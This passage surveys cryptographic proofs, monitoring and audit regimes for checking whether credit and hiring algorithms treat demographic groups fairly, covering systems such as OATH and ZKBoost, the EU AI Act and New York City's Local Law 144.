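Producing a proof for every decision while the applicant waits is slow. According to *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024), FairProof needs about four minutes per applicant for a network with 130 parameters, or about seven and a half years of computing for a million applicants. OATH postpones most of the work and checks group fairness instead.

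The lender first commits to its model and proves that the demographic parity gap on a calibration dataset is below a public limit. When someone applies, they exchange signed messages with the lender, and their software sends the auditor a hash of the application and the decision. This takes about a quarter of a second. Later the lender proves to the auditor, without revealing any application, that the gap across all recorded decisions is below the limit. For a random sample of $\nu$ decisions from each group, it also proves that the committed model made them and that they match the applicants' hashes.

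A sample is enough because a lender that wants to shift the measured gap by $\varepsilon$ has to falsify at least a share $\varepsilon/2$ of one group's decisions. The auditor therefore catches it with probability

$$P(\text{detection})\ge 1-\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}$$

With 3,800 decisions from each group, a lender that understated its gap by one point would have about a five-in-a-billion chance of going undetected. If it understated the gap by a quarter of a point, the chance would be 0.9%. Neither probability depends on how many people applied.

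For a logistic regression on credit default data, the later audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop. Franzese and colleagues estimate that a network with 42.5 million parameters, far larger than most credit models, would need an average of 9.7 seconds per decision. That average assumes a million decisions, which would take 112 days in total.

A US lender could not use OATH's standard version, because the lender would meet the limit by setting a separate cut-off for each group, which is disparate treatment. The later audit would work equally well with a single cut-off, but the lender would have to reduce the gap in some other way.

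### Larger models and real mortgage data

Proofs about much larger models appeared in 2025 and 2026. *FairZK* (2025) has the lender prove a bound on the model's unfairness, calculated from the weights and summary figures about the applicants, instead of running the model on a dataset inside the proof. The proof is fast, but the summary figures have to be right, and a fair model can fail if the bound is too loose.

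*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, which proves that a model's output stays the same for all inputs close to a given one. It encloses each unit's output between two straight lines and combines the lines into bounds on the score. For example, if a ReLU unit's input $z$ lies between −0.9 and 0.1, its output is at most $0.1(z+0.9)$. The lender searches for good lines outside the proof and then proves only that they are valid, which saves most of the work. As with interval bounds, a failed attempt doesn't show that the model is unfair.

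*ZK-SR117* (2026) applies such proofs to 32,768 real US mortgage applications from 2022, divided into 32 batches. The proven gap was within 0.29 points of the true gap in the held-out data. The paper also outlines proofs for other parts of the US guidance on banks' model risk, such as calibration and drift, but does not implement them.

| System | What the lender proves | Tested on | Proving time |
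|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Similar people would get this applicant's decision | Networks with up to 10 hidden units | 1.17 minutes per applicant (German Credit) |
| OATH | The gap in all recorded decisions is below a limit | Logistic regression | 83 minutes per audit |
| *FairZK* | A bound on unfairness, given summary figures | Network with 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| PANDA | The output stays the same near one input | Network with 2.9 million parameters | 5 minutes |
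| *ZK-SR117* | The gap in a sample of applications | 32,768 mortgage applications | Under 4 seconds per batch |

The statements differ too much to rank by their times, but the size of a credit model no longer looks like the main obstacle.

### Verified training

A lender can also prove how it trained the model. *Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this for decision trees, using a training rule that limits how much each split reveals about the protected trait. Suppose 50 men and 50 women reach a split on income, and 40 men and 10 women go one way while 10 men and 40 women go the other. Knowing an applicant's branch then reduces the uncertainty about their sex from 1 bit to 0.72, so the split reveals 0.28 bits. A split that sent 25 men and 25 women each way would reveal nothing about sex. On four datasets, one of them on credit default, a company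 could prove in under two minutes that its tree was fair, and tighter limits made the trees fairer.

Many lenders use boosted trees instead, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou et al., 2026) presents the first proof of correct training for XGBoost, a popular program of this kind. The proof checks the finished trees without repeating the training. It runs the training records through each tree, adds up the statistics at every split, and confirms that no other split would have scored better. For 100 trees and about 30,000 credit card customers, the proof took 22 minutes on a fast local network and 38 on a slower one, and the two computers exchanged 61 gigabytes. The lender has to repeat the procedure for each new auditor, because only an auditor who takes part in the proof can rely on it.

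Training random forests and neural networks also requires random numbers. A lender that picked these numbers could train many models and keep the one it liked best. To prevent this, the lender commits to one random number, the auditor then announces another, and the training uses their sum. The survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) describes such a secure coin flip for random forests in Confidential-PROFITT. The auditor also has to count abandoned runs, because a lender that can restart freely can still choose among the results.

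Verified training can help when inspecting a model's weights can't reveal deliberately hidden behaviour, but it proves only that the training procedure was followed correctly. If a lender correctly trains XGBoost on records of biased loan decisions, it gets a biased model with a valid proof. The lender could also run the procedure with fifty different settings, prove each run correct, and deploy the most profitable model. The auditor still has to measure the deployed model's decisions to learn whether it treats applicants fairly.

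### Audit data that the owner has already seen

A proof about a dataset extends to future applicants only if the dataset represents them. Luck and colleagues showed that a dishonest owner who knows the audit data before committing to a model can pass the audit with a model that performs badly on new data. In one experiment, a model was certified as over 99% accurate on the audit data but was less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same source. The cryptography worked as intended, and every proven statement was true. Six of the nine published certification schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable, including Confidential-PROFITT. FairProof and OATH were not, because their checks cover the applicants who actually use the model.

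The remedy is for the owner to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh data, meaning data that neither the model nor its training could have depended on. Luck and colleagues prove that under this protocol, a model that passes also has the certified property in the wider population, up to a small error. Public benchmarks are not fresh in this sense, and neither is an audit set that the owner largely saw last year. For an approval gap, the auditor returns to ordinary sampling, with new applicants for each audit.

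### Wrong labels and missing decisions

A proof of the approval gap assumes the group labels are correct. In the earlier example, misclassifying applicants made a true gap of 20 points look like 14. With a limit of 15 points, that lender could prove compliance, and the proof would not reveal the mistake. OATH also assumes that applicants report their details truthfully, that nobody invents applicants, and that the lender, applicants and auditor don't collude. Franzese and colleagues leave it to the law to enforce these conditions.

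The proofs also cover only decisions that enter the system. Suppose a lender's committed model approves men and women at the same rate, but staff decide one application in ten by hand and approve 60% of the men and 20% of the women. The overall approval gap is then 4 percentage points, although the proven gap is zero. An auditor can look for missing decisions by comparing the number of approvals in the system with the number of loans on the lender's books. Missing denials are harder to find, because a rejected application produces no loan to count.

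### If the cryptography fails

If a commitment stopped being binding, a lender could match a different model to a string the auditor had already signed. If a proof system stopped being sound, the lender could prove false statements. A failure of secrecy might leak the lender's weights, but the certificates would still be true.

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies named no algorithms and will not publish their methods. The public therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses affect any of these proof systems.

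The systems don't all share foundations, so a single weakness need not affect them all. OATH relies partly on hash functions and authentication codes, while FairProof uses Gnark, a software library whose proofs rely on elliptic curves. According to the statement, the US post-quantum standards are unaffected. But those standards cover encryption and digital signatures, so this doesn't show whether a given zero-knowledge proof is safe.

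Implementation mistakes may be the more immediate risk. Melissaris and colleagues found that earlier proofs of training and inference had gaps that could let a false calculation pass, and they added checks to close them. An auditor should have the proof software reviewed independently and require the lender to archive every committed model. If a scheme later turns out to be weak, the lender can commit to the same model under a better scheme and repeat the proofs.

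### Monitoring real decisions

A regulator can also monitor the lender's decisions instead of relying on proofs. Monitoring covers the whole deployed system, including fixed rules, manual decisions and undeclared models. Such outside checks matter because the material a company provides may differ from its normal operation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite two cases involving Meta. In one, scientists received inconsistent data. In the other, critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study.

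However, monitoring finds harm only after it has happened. With approval rates of 60% and 50%, the betting test described earlier needs roughly 300 pairs of applicants to raise an alarm. By then, about 30 people in the disadvantaged group have been denied loans they would have got at the other group's approval rate. If only 50 members of that group apply each month, the alarm takes about six months. A monitor such as the one by Biewer and colleagues can flag a single suspicious score sooner, but not a gap between groups.

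Monitoring also requires data on which group each applicant belongs to and, for some measures, on who repaid. Approval rates are available at once, but it may take three years to learn whether the predicted risk of a three-year loan was right. If the gap between groups grows, either the model or the mix of applicants may have changed. If the lender can use a commitment to prove that the same model made the decisions throughout, the cause must be a change in the applicants or in the data about them.

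The lender normally keeps the records that a monitor uses. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) propose a signed record for every credit decision. The lender hashes the records in batches, then hashes the results together until a single signed string covers them all, so any later change to a record can be detected. In a test with synthetic applicants, creating 10,000 records took about an eighth of a second. However, the design assumes that the lender is honest, and a dishonest one could sign a record of a decision that the model it committed to never made.

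OATH closes much of this gap, because applicants send their own hashes and the lender must prove that the committed model made the sampled decisions. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, a later paper on the same system by Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, argues that a certificate based on fixed data can't guarantee fairness once the applicants change, and its method certifies the model on the data it receives in use. The certification still happens after the decisions, so an applicant whom the model wrongly rejected gets evidence for a complaint but not the loan.

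## What regulators accept in place of a guarantee

In a US civil case, an applicant who sues over a denied loan only has to show that discrimination is more likely than not, and the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. Legislators also set penalties, require repeated checks, and make firms keep documents before anyone complains. These measures need much weaker evidence than a formal proof, but they work only if somebody looks at the evidence and can act on it.

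Penalties can make up for weak detection, up to a point. Suppose an unlawful model earns a lender an extra $1 million, and the regulator would detect it one time in ten. The fine has to exceed $10 million to make the violation unprofitable on average. If the detection rate is one in a hundred, the fine has to exceed $100 million.

### US supervision of lenders' models

US bank supervisors treat a credit model mainly as a financial risk to the bank. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance on how banks should develop, validate and monitor their models. They and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026.

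Under both versions of the guidance, the bank examines its own models and government examiners review the work. Examiners have broad powers to inspect a bank's records, so access is rarely a problem. But OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new version sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if the bank breaks a law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

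The guidance excludes generative AI and rule-based software that has no statistical or economic theory behind it. It therefore covers an ordinary credit classifier but not a language model that assesses mortgage applications, like the four that Agarwal and colleagues tested. It may also exclude a simple fixed rule that rejects some people before they reach the classifier. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance.

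Validation of this kind protects applicants only indirectly. In Coots and colleagues' audit of personal loans, the lender earned more on loans to women than to men, so a bank that looked only for unexpected losses would have had little reason to correct the error.

Regulation B protects applicants to some extent by requiring lenders to give specific reasons for a denial. The CFPB published a circular in 2022 on how this duty applies to complex algorithms, but withdrew it on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. In another circular, printed in the Federal Register, the CFPB (2024) said that lenders using AI may not pick reasons from a sample checklist if those reasons don't accurately describe why they denied the loan. The duty doesn't depend on either circular. But each applicant sees only their own denial letter, which isn't enough to show a pattern across groups.

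The CFPB now focuses on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to the account of its spring 2026 report to Congress in Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). An email about why the lender chose an input might be such evidence, but an approval gap is not, however precisely an auditor measures it.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

A disparate-impact case can continue even after the lender shows that its practice serves a legitimate need. Under the test that the CFPB removed from Regulation B, the practice was still unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative could reasonably meet the same need. Whether such an alternative exists still matters for home loans and under state law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists New Jersey, Massachusetts, California, New York and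 Illinois among the states where authorities may still pursue disparate-impact claims.

A lender searches for an alternative by training many versions of its model. It might drop an input, change the settings, or penalize the approval gap during training. It then discards the versions that predict clearly worse and compares the approval gaps of the rest. The alternative can't use race or sex to make decisions, because that would be disparate treatment.

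Deciding what counts as "clearly worse" is the difficult part. In the credit-card data that Blattner and colleagues used, a targeted constraint nearly removed the approval gap but raised the squared error by about 11%. A lender could call that a serious loss of accuracy even if a plaintiff considered it small, and no statute specifies how much accuracy a lender has to give up for each point of the gap.

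A search can also mislead by chance. Suppose a lender trains 50 models that all have a true gap of 6 points, and measures each on a separate sample with a standard error of one point. The model with the smallest measured gap will appear to have a gap of about 3.8 points. The lender should therefore measure the chosen model again on fresh applicants. If the search finds no better model, that is weak evidence that none exists, since the lender may not have looked very hard.

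### Upstart and Earnest

In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a US campaign group, requested quotes for invented borrowers from Upstart, a company whose software assesses personal loans for banks. For a $30,000 loan over five years, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid almost $3,500 more than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. This paired test with black-box access showed that the university affected the quotes, but it did not show how the model treated Upstart's real applicants.

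Later that year Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax act as an independent monitor. The monitor had information about the model and its applicants that queries could not have provided. In four reports published between 2021 and 2024, it found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than White ones, and it searched for alternative models. By the final report, the monitor and the company could not agree on how much accuracy an acceptable alternative could lose. Upstart had entered the agreement voluntarily, and the monitor could recommend a model but not impose one.

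A state attorney general can demand documents from a company. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact. An outside test might have revealed the disadvantage, but evidence that a company never tested for it has to come from the company. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and report to the state. No court ruled on the allegations.

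Both cases gave outsiders a better view of a lender's model than published results could. But one depended on the company's consent and the other on a state's willingness to investigate, so neither shows what happens at lenders that nobody has chosen for review.

### The EU's rules for credit scoring

The EU's AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The rules for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. Systems already in use by then stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If routine retraining counts as such a change, it would bring an existing system under the rules.

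The provider, meaning the firm that develops the system or markets it under its own name, does the assessment. Under the procedure reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies its design and development process. No outside body has to confirm the result. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the Commission may later require outside assessment, taking into account how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

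Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial modifications. This resembles the audits by Ajarra and Basu in which the owner declares a family of future models. But their method requires evidence about the gap of any replacement, while the Act relies on the provider's documentation.

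*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, notes that banks must also assess how these systems affect fundamental rights before using them. Most companies that break the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

For regulated lenders, the national financial supervisor enforces the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, the supervisor gets full access to the documentation and to the data sets used for training, validation and testing. It gets the source code only if the code is necessary to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient.

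The order of access suits hand-written software better than learned models, because a learned model's source code reveals little about its fairness. The article also doesn't mention weights. The data sets are more useful than the source code, and a supervisor that can also query the system has most of what it needs to measure an approval gap.

The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to test for bias. Providers, and now banks that merely use a system, may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin if no other data would suffice. This could remove the need to guess a person's background from a surname and address. However, one condition is that no other party may access the data, which seems to prevent an outside auditor from receiving the records. The auditor would then have to trust the bank's calculations or ask for a cryptographic proof about them.

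Public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can get documents through the supervisor, which must request them from the provider or the bank if necessary. A rejected applicant has no such right under these provisions, but could complain to one of those bodies.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

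The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race, each sex and each combination of the two by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8, which is the limit under the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although doing so may break other laws.

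When a tool produces a score instead of a decision, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median, even if the employer uses a much higher cut-off. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve, with the women's average a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The published ratio of women's to men's shares, measured at the median, would be 0.85, which meets the four-fifths rule. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, the ratio for its actual decisions would be 0.70, below the rule's threshold of 0.80.

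Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if a tool's output is the sole or most important factor in a decision, or overrides other conclusions. A missing audit therefore doesn't prove a violation, a situation that *Null Compliance* (2024) calls "null compliance".

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours locating and transcribing 44 reports, which contained 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that over 98% of them use applicant-tracking software.

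In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding in *Null Compliance* that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The 13 reports in that study contained 386 ratios, about 30 each, so if 4% are low, the average report has more than one low ratio. Some low ratios will be noise from small groups. The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

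Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and in several audits they far outnumbered those who had. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If $a$ applicants are known to belong to a group, the tool selected $s$ of them, and $x$ applicants are unknown, the group's selection rate lies between

$$\frac{s}{a+x}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

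if all the unknown applicants belong to it. In the example above, 50 applicants of unknown sex would put the women's selection rate anywhere between 27% and 60%. With the men's rate held at 50%, the ratio could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2.

Across the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under this assumption. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure falls to 28%. The audits can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

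Many reports were also not about the employer that published them. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much came from the publishing employer. Auditors may also use test data if there is too little real data, as they did in 16% of reports. One auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit contained no information about the tool.

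A yearly audit should at least reveal changes, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, it was hard to tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had.

### The city's enforcement

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, which called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city department responsible for enforcement had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it.

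Complaints are a poor way to trigger enforcement of this kind of law, even when the complaint line works, because candidates may not know that software rejected them and can't see how it treated anyone else. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for a violation that lasts a year. That would be a serious sum for many employers, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the time they published. The department has since agreed to follow most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing companies and having them demonstrate their tools.

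| | US guidance on bank models | EU rules for credit scoring | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Model design, validation and monitoring | Documentation, data and quality management | Selection rates by race and sex |
| Who examines it | The bank, with review by government examiners | The provider | An auditor the employer engages |
| Access | Examiners can inspect the bank's records | Supervisors get documents and data, and source code as a last resort | The auditor gets data from the employer or vendor; the public gets a summary |
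| After a failure | No criticism for departing from the guidance alone | Correction and possible fines | No consequence for a low ratio; fines for breaking the audit and notice rules |

None of the three regimes requires an outsider to inspect a lender's or employer's learned model as a matter of routine.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Local Law 144 calls its auditors independent, but the employer or the software vendor selects and pays them. An auditor who publishes unfavorable results may not get the next contract. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, distinguish this arrangement from oversight by people who have no contract with the firm. They also warn about the audited firm's control over publication, and cite the conflicting accounts of an audit that the hiring-software company HireVue commissioned from a consultancy.

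A firm can also influence the result by choosing what the auditor sees. Gerchick and colleagues mention "discrimination-hacking", which means picking the data or model with the best-looking figures. An employer could also look among the 11 auditors in their sample for one with convenient methods. One auditor gave "passed" verdicts even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

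Auditors can report differently when the companies they audit don't pay them. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the pollution regulator, which normally let factories hire their own auditors. For a random half of the factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered most. It also concerned smokestacks, where a second measurement is easy. A regulator could do something similar with lenders by redoing the calculations in a few audits from the original records.

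Government auditors can overlook problems even though they have no client to please. Raji and colleagues point out that the US standards institute tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. When it did measure them, after outside researchers had raised the issue, it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than White men.

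A firm may also leave part of its system out of the audit. An employer can decide that a tool is not covered, and a bank may submit its classifier but not the rules that run before it. A regulator can reduce this risk by sampling real decisions and asking the firm to show which software or employee made each one. If the firm can't account for a denial, the audit has missed part of the system.

### The argument over mandatory deep access

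*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) argues for compulsory audits of the data, the model and its deployment, carried out by professionals who follow set standards under government oversight. In its invented example, an insurer's customers complain about high prices. The auditor submits test applications and finds that people in certain parts of town pay more. The auditor needs access to the insurer's systems to find the cause, which is old accident data from a time when more young drivers lived there.

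A regulator's power to compel access to a model matters as much as how deep that access goes. Upstart voluntarily let a monitor in, and employers under Local Law 144 choose what to disclose, but the firms with the most to hide have the least reason to do either. If a regulator can demand access, a firm's refusal becomes evidence against it, or at least a violation in its own right.

Cost is a real objection, especially for small lenders. EU legislators postponed their rules partly because compliance had proved more burdensome than they expected, and the US agencies aim their guidance at large banks. Access to a model's weights adds little to an estimate of the approval gap, so a regulator could limit the expense by requiring decision records from every lender and inspecting the model only when the records look suspicious. A central public archive and a standard machine-readable format, both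 of which Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would cost almost nothing and would have saved them most of those hundreds of hours.

Lenders also fear for their trade secrets. This is a good argument against publishing a model, but a weaker one against showing it to a supervisor, because EU rules already require supervisors to keep it confidential. Secrecy also prevents the public from checking whether the supervisor did its job. If the 32 audits had not been public, the Comptroller could not have counted the problems that the city had missed.

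The hardest objection to answer is that audits reassure people who should stay worried. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit apparently did not report how many applicants were in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result in green. A deeper audit would deserve more trust, but a firm could advertise it just as misleadingly, and more people would believe the claim. Regulators could limit the damage by requiring every audit summary to include the smallest gap the audit could have detected, the share of applicants whose race or sex was unknown, and the version of the model examined.

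The evidence from New York counts strongly against shallow audits that nobody checks. It offers much less support for giving auditors deep access to models, because the city's auditors often lacked basic facts, such as applicants' race, that they could not have learned by inspecting a model's weights.
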